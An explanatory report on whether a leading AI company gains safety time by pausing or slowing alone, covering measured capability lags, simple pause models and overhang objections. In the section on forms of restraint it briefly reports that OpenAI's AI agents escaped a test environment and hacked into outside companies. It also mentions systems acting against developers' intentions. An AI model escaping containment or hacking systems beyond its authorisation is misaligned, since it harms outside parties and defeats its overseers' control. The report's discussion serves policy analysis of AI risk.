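# Does a Short Lead Undercut the Case for an AI Leader to Slow Down Alone?

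## What is the dispute about?

The frontier of artificial intelligence consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the term also covers the companies that build them. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), OpenAI, Meta and regulators adopted the term to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from the rest. In late 2026, several frontier companies are within weeks or months of one another, and some of their leaders say that the systems they plan to build next could be dangerous. The dispute is about whether the leading company would gain useful time by slowing down or stopping on its own, or would only give up its lead to the next company.

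Companies consider slowing down because of two dangers. People could use a powerful AI system to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and a system could act against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes both in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He adds that AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could progress faster than people's ability to understand and control the result.

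Three American companies released new top models within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, three models in Google's Gemini 4 series between the 10th and the 18th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek also compete near the front.

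Which company leads depends on the measure. Arena is a website where users compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. In the last week of November, its general table had three Google models at the top and no OpenAI model in the first ten, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic held the first two places in Arena's separate table for building web pages. Arena's votes measure users' preferences, which are not the same as models' abilities. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks from eleven fields and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they found it weak at software engineering. A company considering whether to slow down alone may therefore not be sure that it is ahead.

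A lead is the time, in months, by which one developer reaches a given capability before another, and the developer behind has a lag of the same length. Ranking scores do not translate directly into months, and release dates can mislead because a company may keep a finished model to itself for a long time. At the end of November 2026, Amodei estimated that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. He has a stake in the answer, but both sides of the dispute now argue over his figures.

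### Four ways to hold back

Unilateral restraint means that a developer holds back without any promise that others will do the same. It can take four forms.

- Pausing training: the developer stops training its most capable models for a time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident forced it to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.
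- Slowing research: the developer goes on improving its models, but at a lower rate. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.
- Delaying one training run: the developer postpones a single large project and carries on with the rest. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027.
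- Withholding a finished model: the developer trains a model and then keeps it from general release. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from February to June 2026, by Amodei's account as TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* relays it.

Withholding a finished model, delaying a training run and pausing all training set a company back in different ways. A developer that withholds a finished model loses sales, but it can still use the model internally, so it may keep its full lead in capability. A developer that pauses all training gives up capability as well. A delayed run falls somewhere in between. While Anthropic's run waits, smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). An argument that rules out a year-long pause may therefore apply only weakly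 to a six-week delay.

Since the summer of 2026, people in the industry have called milder measures of this kind "pacing". Amodei defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they are, without halting training or technical progress.

### The two positions

The case against one company slowing down alone starts from its short lead. Suppose the nearest rivals are three months behind and keep working. A leader that stops for a year stays ahead for three months and is then behind for nine. The world reaches a dangerous capability slightly later, and a company that chose not to stop gets there first. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a single lab's pause would accomplish little. He cites a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic reasoned that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without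 producing the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

RogerDearnaley put illustrative numbers on this reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If things go well about 80 percent of the time when the leader builds advanced AI quickly, but only about 60 percent of the time when anyone else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This conclusion assumes that somebody else will build at much the same speed whatever the leader does, and that the leader is right to think itself the most careful company. Felstead notes that every lab can believe this about itself, in which case they would all keep building.

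Supporters of restraint dispute the assumption about speed. They argue that the leading company speeds up its rivals by showing them which methods work and what customers will pay for, and that its progress gives them a reason to hurry. Amodei grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that slows down should remove some of that pressure. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this admission against Anthropic, arguing that its race for the lead induces others to race too and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that an example can work from there, but less powerfully.

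They also say the time is worth having. Amodei argued in September that today's models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about how AI goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. But he was arguing for a coordinated slowdown, and a year or two is several times longer than any lead he thinks one American company has over another, so by his figures a company that slowed down alone for that long would lose its lead.

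The remaining argument for restraint is that one company's conduct can influence the others. Amodei reports that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He does not name the practices. A rival would probably be less willing to copy a pause that would delay it by months than a policy that helps it hire.

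Nearly everyone in the argument would rather have all the leading companies slow down together than have one do it alone. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, and thezvi objects that he does not explain how the company would find that out. The dispute is over whether a leading company should slow down alone when the danger is serious but uncertain, its rivals are close, and no agreement binds them.

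### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essays

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed within a year, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

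No lab paused. Aguirre, who organised the letter, wrote on its first anniversary that the companies had, if anything, sped up (*The Pause Letter*, 2024). Felstead's explanation is that no company could be confident that the others would follow. The episode is weaker evidence about unilateral restraint than it may look, because the letter asked for a joint pause and no company tried pausing alone. It does show how little a public appeal achieved without a way to check compliance.

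Critics of the pause proposed in 2023 had already objected that other countries would catch up. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered that six months was too short for that. That answer is harder to defend on Amodei's figures of November 2026, since six months would use up at least half of the usual American lead over Chinese models. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense for a different reason. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, so the labs would have had no good use for the time.

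In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive's reason was that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

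In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, because competition pressured each company and country not to slow down alone.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower progress and set out a three-step plan, from independent inspectors inside companies to agreements between governments. In a second essay, on 30 November, he proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

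In 2023, the claim that no company could risk stopping alone was a reason to ignore the call for a pause. By July 2026, the people calling for a slowdown were making the same claim themselves and concluding from it that governments must help.

### Fast followers and parallel rivals

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of competitor is behind the leader. A fast follower reaches a capability soon after the leader does, partly by learning from the leader. It may train its own model on the outputs of the leader's stronger one (distillation), copy published methods, or steal the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. A parallel rival reaches the same capability at about the same time through its own work, and would get there without the leader's example.

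Two competitors can have the same lag and still differ in this way. Suppose a leader has a parallel rival and a fast follower, each four months behind. If the leader stops, both draw level about four months later, because they can still learn from what it has already achieved. The parallel rival then continues at its old pace and moves ahead. Without that rival, the fast follower would have to find the way forward on its own and would probably slow down, but now it can copy the rival instead. One parallel rival may therefore be enough to undo most of what the leader's restraint would otherwise have achieved.

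The evidence on whether rivals are mostly parallel developers or followers is mixed. The cluster of American releases in November 2026 suggests parallel development, since no company could build a top model from a competitor's launch in a week. It is not proof, because companies consider each other's releases when choosing their own dates and may have reached the underlying capability months apart. RogerDearnaley suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder and that Chinese companies have begun to fall behind as a result. That would make the Chinese companies at least partly followers, but he offers no measurements.

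Whether rivals learn from the leader's models or develop their own in parallel also affects which kind of restraint is worth trying. If the leader withholds a finished model, followers can't distil it, but the only effect on a parallel rival is that it has one less product to compete with. If the leader delays a training run, a parallel rival gains the full length of the delay, while a follower gains less because the model it would have learned from also arrives late.

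## How far behind are the rivals?

### How a lag becomes a number of months

Researchers measure a follower's lag by finding the first model from a leading company that scored at least as high as the follower's new model on the same scale, then counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Intelligence Index, which combines results from a set of hard benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

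This kind of lag is smallest on the day the follower releases its model, then grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. The lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the follower's average lag over the year.

A single benchmark is a poor scale because new models usually reach the top of it within one to three years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a method from exam design, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose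 ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that were not tested on exactly the same tasks.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 400-point lead on that scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

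### The leading American companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score on Epoch AI's index for about a year. The next longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

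A company's lead can outlast its model's time at the top, because companies sometimes replace their own leading model. The website Globaia counts only 12 changes from one company to another in Epoch AI's data since March 2023. If both counts are right, a company replaced its own model in at least five of the 17 changes. Twelve changes since early 2024 come to one every two or three months, which fits Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

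Leads this short are smaller than the measurement error. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the lead in March 2025, a score of 144.6, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 142.6 to 147.3. That interval is as wide as about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI's o3 took the lead 16 days later with 147.1, which lies inside the interval, so o3 may not have been the better model.

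The order was no clearer in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes the Intelligence Index, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second at its release, although the model had come first in Kan and colleagues' tests of professional work. A company near the top can still say with some confidence that it is within three months of its nearest American rival.

### Closed and open-weight models

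The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it, and the developer cannot take it back. The lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly the time between a leading company having a capability and everybody having it.

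Epoch AI put this lag at three months on average in October 2025. In May 2026 it put the lag since the start of the year at four months, or 8 points on its index. The two May figures are hard to reconcile, because at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise by 8 points.

Part of the explanation is probably that the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 140, the next one scores 148 seven months later, and an open-weight model reaches 142 three months after that. Counting from the first closed model to score at least 142, the lag is three months. If we instead draw a straight line between the two closed models, the frontier passed 142 about five months before the second one came out, so the lag is about eight months. Both answers are valid, but the shorter one is measured from the release of an actual product, while the longer one is a better guide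 to how much work the follower still has to do.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at skill in cyberattacks. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which uses two kinds of test. One kind, narrow tasks, checks single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, then matched open-weight models with closed ones that did about as well. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, five months older.

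The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got no further than Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as the weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI said it had not tried hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

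AISI warned that open-weight developers might not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Later figures show no sign that the gap kept closing. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a cyber comparison from 16 October 2026 in which the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In September, Epoch AI had found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI and AISI use different cyber tests, so comparing their results doesn't prove that the gap widened over the summer.

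### American and Chinese developers

The open-weight models AISI tested were all Chinese, so the gap between closed and open-weight models overlaps with the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI finds that since 2023, every model to lead its index has been American and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

On 1 May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own tests had put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of two months. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw any results, and developers could not have trained on two of them. On those nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

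The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned the finding, arguing that Artificial Analysis shows a steady gap where CAISI shows a widening one, and that CAISI, as a US agency, probably has a political agenda. CAISI's next result went against that suspicion. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) placed the new Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and on cyber tasks level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

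Estimates diverged most over one model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it upset American leaders who had taken comfort in a lag of six to 12 months. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in Arena's comparison of web-page coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put the lag at four months at the very least and probably six, partly because Moonshot had run the benchmarks at maximum effort, which usually means letting the model produce far more text than its American competitors did.

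Government test results were closer to thezvi's view, at least on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI did not estimate the lag in months. But three to five months is a fair guess for these skills, because Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which matched the closed models of February, and fell well short of the best ones.

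Kimi K3's near-match faded within two months. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Reports from the autumn differ on whether the gap between US and Chinese models is narrowing or widening. On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper, and its figure is a gap in scores, which is a poor guide to the lag in time. When several models score near the top of a test, gaining the last 3 percent can take many months. On 27 November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall behind by up to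 nine months because of export controls, chip technology that is still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured a lag that long for a Chinese model released in 2026.

| Gap | Measured by | Date | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American companies | Epoch AI, as told by The Decoder | February 2024 to June 2026 | Time each model held the top score on Epoch's index | About 7 weeks (median) |
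| Closed and open-weight | Epoch AI | October 2025 | Epoch's index | 3 months (average) |
| Closed and open-weight | Epoch AI | May 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months (average) |
| Closed and open-weight | yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Closed and open-weight | AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Closed and open-weight | Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months |
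| Closed and open-weight | Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| American and Chinese | Epoch AI | From 2023 to at least December 2025 | Epoch's index | 7 months (average), from 4 to 14 |
| American and Chinese | CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| American and Chinese | CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| American and Chinese | thezvi | July 2026 | Kimi K3, by personal judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

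### Where release dates mislead

All of these lags are measured between release dates, but a company tests a model before releasing it and often uses it in its own research. Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Lotz reported, would make no sense if companies kept new models out of their research until the public launch.

Counting from public release can understate a rival's lag by months. A rival that matched Claude Mythos in August 2026 would have been two months behind its June release, but six months behind Anthropic, which already had the model in February. Outside testers may never see the strongest version. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, they could not score Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. The older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 8 percent of the Intelligence Index tasks given to the public Claude Fable 5, because Fable's safeguards had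 flagged them. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* relays Epoch AI's warning that closed companies keep their best models out of the comparison, so Epoch's four-month estimate may be too low.

Companies behind the leader also hold models back. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Between two American companies, these delays may roughly cancel out, but neither can check because it has to guess what the other hasn't released.

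### Matching on tests and matching in use

A model can match a leading model on benchmarks and still do worse at real work, partly because developers can train on public tests or on questions like them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Private tests can overstate the gap if the testers use an outside host that runs the open-weight model badly.

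### A working range for late 2026

The evidence supports a lag of one to three months between the leading American companies, four to seven months for the best open-weight models, and four to nine months for the best Chinese developers. Claims that China is only weeks behind rest on one model's benchmark scores in the month of its release. Amodei's upper figure of twelve months for Chinese models is longer than any measured in 2026, though he knows about Anthropic's unreleased models and the testers do not. Unreleased models could lengthen the open-weight and Chinese lags by a few months. They could lengthen or shorten the lag between American companies, so a company that believes it is two months ahead could already be level or behind.

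## How much time does a leader gain by pausing alone?

If a rival is three months behind, a leader that pauses for six months delays dangerous AI by less than six months. A small model with invented numbers illustrates why, and what would have to be different for a longer pause to gain more time. The model is original to this report and is not a forecast.

### The longest delay a lone pause can cause

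Suppose the leader needs G more months of work to reach a danger threshold, the level of capability at which an AI system could do catastrophic harm if its safeguards failed. One rival works at the same speed and is L months behind. If nobody pauses, the leader crosses the threshold at month G and the rival at month G + L.

Now let the leader stop today for P months and then resume at its old speed. It crosses at month G + P. A rival that takes no notice still crosses at month G + L. What matters for the world is the earlier of the two dates:

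first crossing = G + min(P, L)

Here min(P, L) is the smaller of P and L, so the world gains at most L months, however long the leader pauses. If G = 12, L = 3 and P = 6, the leader crosses at month 18 and the rival at month 15, so the six-month pause gains the world only three months and the rival crosses first. If the leader had paused for only two months, it would have crossed at month 14, still a month ahead of the rival, and the world would have gained two months.

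Pausing for more than three months therefore delays only the leader. Under RogerDearnaley's illustrative odds, the six-month pause would gain those three months of delay but cut the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

The lags that researchers measured in 2026 can serve as estimates of L. If an American company paused while American rivals one to three months behind it kept going, the world would gain one to three months. If its only serious rivals were Chinese, the gain would be four to nine months. If the company were wrong about being ahead, its pause would gain no time, because the real leader wouldn't have stopped.

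### The lead as a budget

Slowing down gains no more time than stopping. If the leader works at half speed, the rival gains half a month on it every month, so a three-month lead lasts six months. By then the leader has done three months' worth of work and has nine left, so if it returns to full speed it crosses at month 15, level with the rival. That is a gain of three months, the same as from stopping. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts a year, and the leader still crosses at month 15. In general, a leader that is L months ahead and works at a fraction s of its normal speed keeps its lead for L/(1 − s) months and loses L months of progress over that time.

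The leader can therefore use its lead all at once or a little at a time, now or just before the threshold, but it can't use more than L in total without falling behind. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for safety work by how much time would be available for it. Strong international cooperation would provide about ten years, and a US government determined to protect its country's lead would provide one to three. A leading company acting alone would have two to nine months. The lags between American companies in late 2026 put the leading company at or below the bottom of that range.

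Using the whole lead for a pause may be a mistake. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarises a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. The company would keep developing its systems until they could automate both AI research and safety research, then pause, because safety work would go much faster with their help. The pause should use most of the lead but not all of it. Afterwards the company would hand much of the work to AI systems, which would need some of the lead left to proceed carefully while competitors raced.

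The roadmap also considers a leader that deliberately gives up its lead. The company would stop improving its models, put everything into safety research and give the results to whichever rival ends up in front. In the small model, the threshold still arrives at month 15, so the world gains no extra time. The only benefit is the research, and only if the new leader uses it. The roadmap's contributors doubt that competitors would manage to use it, although they note that this doubt is convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. They also think chief executives would almost certainly refuse to follow such a plan.

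### If the rival depends on the leader

The calculation changes if the rival is a fast follower and not a parallel rival. Suppose the follower moves at normal speed until it reaches the level where the leader stopped, since that path is already known to work. Beyond that level it has nobody to copy, and it moves at a fraction f of its normal speed. It reaches the leader's level at month L and then needs G/f months for the remaining work, so it crosses at

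L + G/f

If f is 0.5, the follower crosses at month 3 + 24, or month 27. The leader crosses at G + P, so it can pause for at most L + G(1/f − 1) months without the follower getting there first. That limit is three months when f is 1 and 15 months when f is 0.5.

| Rival's speed without a leader to follow (f) | Month at which the rival crosses | Longest pause before the rival crosses first |
|---|---|---|
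| 1 (no slowdown) | 15 | 3 months |
| 0.75 | 19 | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 27 | 15 months |
| 0.25 | 51 | 39 months |

*G = 12 and L = 3 throughout.*

Against a follower with f = 0.5, the six-month pause looks much better. The leader still crosses first, at month 18, and the world gains all six months. However, the leader loses its lead, because the follower draws level at month 3 and is a month and a half of work ahead when the leader restarts at month 6. The leader passes it at month 9, but the follower can then copy the leader again and stays close behind.

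Much of the dispute over a lone pause is therefore about f. People who say that somebody else will build the same thing at much the same speed are assuming that f is close to 1. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which implies that f is less than 1, but he gives no figure. Lowering f from 1 to 0.5 makes the leader's possible pause five times as long, while adding or removing a month of lag changes it by only a month.

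How long the leader can pause also depends on when it stops. If f is 0.5, a leader that stops a year before the threshold can pause for 15 months. One that stops a month before can pause for only four, because the follower would lose the leader's help on only one month of work. This is a drawback of the roadmap's plan to pause late, when safety research is most productive. Pausing earlier gives the leader more time against a follower, but weaker models to study.

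The roadmap makes an exception for the case where China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models and methods, in which slowing down early is "basically free". This fits the reasoning above, because such a rival has a short lag and a very low f. It can't get far past the leader, so the leader loses little by waiting. American companies might then match the pace China could manage alone.

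### A published version of the same idea

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries without assuming that the follower's speed changes suddenly when it reaches the leader's level. Each month the follower advances through its own research, at a speed a, and through diffusion, the ideas it picks up from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less to pick up and slows down as it catches up. The leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead.

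How much longer depends on one number, u, which is diffusion divided by own research at the moment of the halt. The time the follower needs to catch up, divided by the original lead, is

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a rival that learns nothing from the leader, u is 0 and the ratio is 1, as with the parallel rival above. If four-fifths of the follower's progress comes from the leader, u is about 4 and the ratio is about 2. A six-month lead then lasts 12 months.

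The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption of the model. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated what share of the follower's progress must come from the leader for both to be true. If the lead is four months and the catch-up time is still 12, the share is 94 percent. If the lead is eight months, it is 58 percent. Nobody has measured the share directly.

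In Gan's main calibration, the follower's own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. If f were that low in the small model, the leader could pause for nearly seven years. This is more a reason to be careful with f than to expect such a pause to be safe, because Gan's follower is a country, and an American company with its own top researchers probably depends on its rivals much less.

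Gan also finds that a leader can slow down a great deal without being overtaken. The follower never passes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, though the gap narrows, which shortens the time the leader could later stop without losing its lead. In the small model with f at 0.5, a leader that works at half speed all the way to the threshold crosses it at month 24. The follower catches up at month 6 but can't get ahead. The slowdown gains the world a year, compared with three months against a parallel rival.

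### More than one rival

A real leader has several rivals, and the first to cross the threshold limits how much time a pause can gain. That rival may not be the closest one. Suppose the follower with f = 0.5 is three months behind and a parallel rival is five months behind. The follower would cross at month 27 if it were the only rival, but the parallel rival crosses at month 17, so the world gains at most five months.

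The longest pause the leader can take drops from 15 months to five. The time gained is again min(P, L), where L is the leader's lead over the parallel rival.

### Chips and ideas gathered during the pause

In the small model, a paused company comes back exactly as it left. In practice, it keeps buying chips, and its researchers may keep having ideas. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, describes two extremes. In one, the company resumes at its old rate and is set back by the length of the pause. In the other, it jumps to where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and where it falls determines how much of the lead, if any, a pause uses up.

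Gan's assumptions give one point in between. The computing power a developer has installed doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. Put this into the small model, with the 12 months of work now counted at the leader's growing speed. A leader that pauses for P months crosses at the month T for which

2^(T/12) − 2^(P/12) = 1

A six-month pause then delays the leader by only 3.3 months, to month 15.3, and the leader could pause for about five and a half months before a parallel rival with a three-month lag crossed the threshold first. But each month of pause also gains the world less time, because the leader recovers some of it afterwards. A three-month pause now delays the crossing by 1.6 months, to month 13.6, instead of by three months, to month 15. A leader that caught up completely would lose none of its lead and would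 not delay the threshold at all, though it would still have had the months of the pause for safety work on its existing models.

AI Impacts gives reasons to think that catching up is harder than this arithmetic suggests. A company learns to do a very large training run partly by doing a somewhat smaller one first. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up the research itself, and a company that stops improving its models loses some of all three. I would add that when a company pauses alone, its researchers can move to companies that haven't paused.

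The rival also gains chips during a pause. Gan calculates that if both countries paused for a year and the follower then broke the pause, it would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12, even though the capability gap hadn't changed.

### Does a pause store up a jump?

The possibility of catching up also underlies an objection to pausing at all. An overhang is the chips, money and ideas that accumulate during a pause and that developers could quickly turn into much stronger models once they resume. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, named a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase the danger from AI, even though delay would leave more time for safety research. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* describes the worry that if progress stops and then leaps, safety researchers will have less time with the most advanced models,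 and society will have less time to adjust to each level of capability before the next arrives.

Gan's model produces a leap of this sort. In the calibration, a leader that halts for three years and then resumes takes 3.6 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Without the pause, that stretch, which is also the most dangerous, would have taken 18 months at full speed.

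The fullest reply is *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post written in August 2023 and published later. It argues that the objection puts a side effect of pausing above its main effect, which is to buy time, and that such a claim needs good evidence. A pause on large training runs would also reduce investment in chip design, chip factories and research, and fewer people would enter the field, so the overhang would be smaller than a simple projection of current trends suggests. Using it up would take time, because many steps in building a stronger model must happen in sequence. If developers needed a year or two to do so, safety researchers would have about as long with the most advanced models as they would have had without a pause.

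A commenter on the post replied that after a three-year pause, three new generations of graphics chips would let a developer buy 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Algorithms would improve at least as much, bringing the combined gain to about 4,000 times, and growing budgets would raise it to about 32,000 times. The commenter added that chip makers would keep developing chips anyway, for video games and for running existing models. Another commenter agreed with the post about a pause on all AI research, but thought that a pause on only the largest training runs, the kind of pause governments might really impose, would leave about 90 percent of the problem in place.

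The figure of 32,000 overstates the jump in ability because it measures the increase in computing power. On Gan's square-root assumption, that increase would make research about 180 times as fast, and only if the company had the data centres, electricity and experience to use all the computing power at once. Still, the commenters make the stronger argument about partial pauses. Demand for running AI models has grown enormously since 2023, and revenue from it would keep paying for new chips during a ban on large training runs.

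Some supporters of a negotiated slowdown now plan for an overhang. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's July 2026 interview, describes a US-China deal under which chips added after the agreement would be destroyed if the deal broke down. Each side could trigger the destruction through kill switches in the other's hardware.

The overhang objection is weaker for a single company that pauses for a few months, though not for the reasons the LessWrong post gives. The pause would hardly affect world demand for chips, since competitors would keep buying them. But if the company's computing power doubles every six months, it would grow by only about 40 percent in three months. And when the company resumed, its rapid progress would mostly bring it back to a level its rivals had already reached, so it would not suddenly introduce anything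 new.

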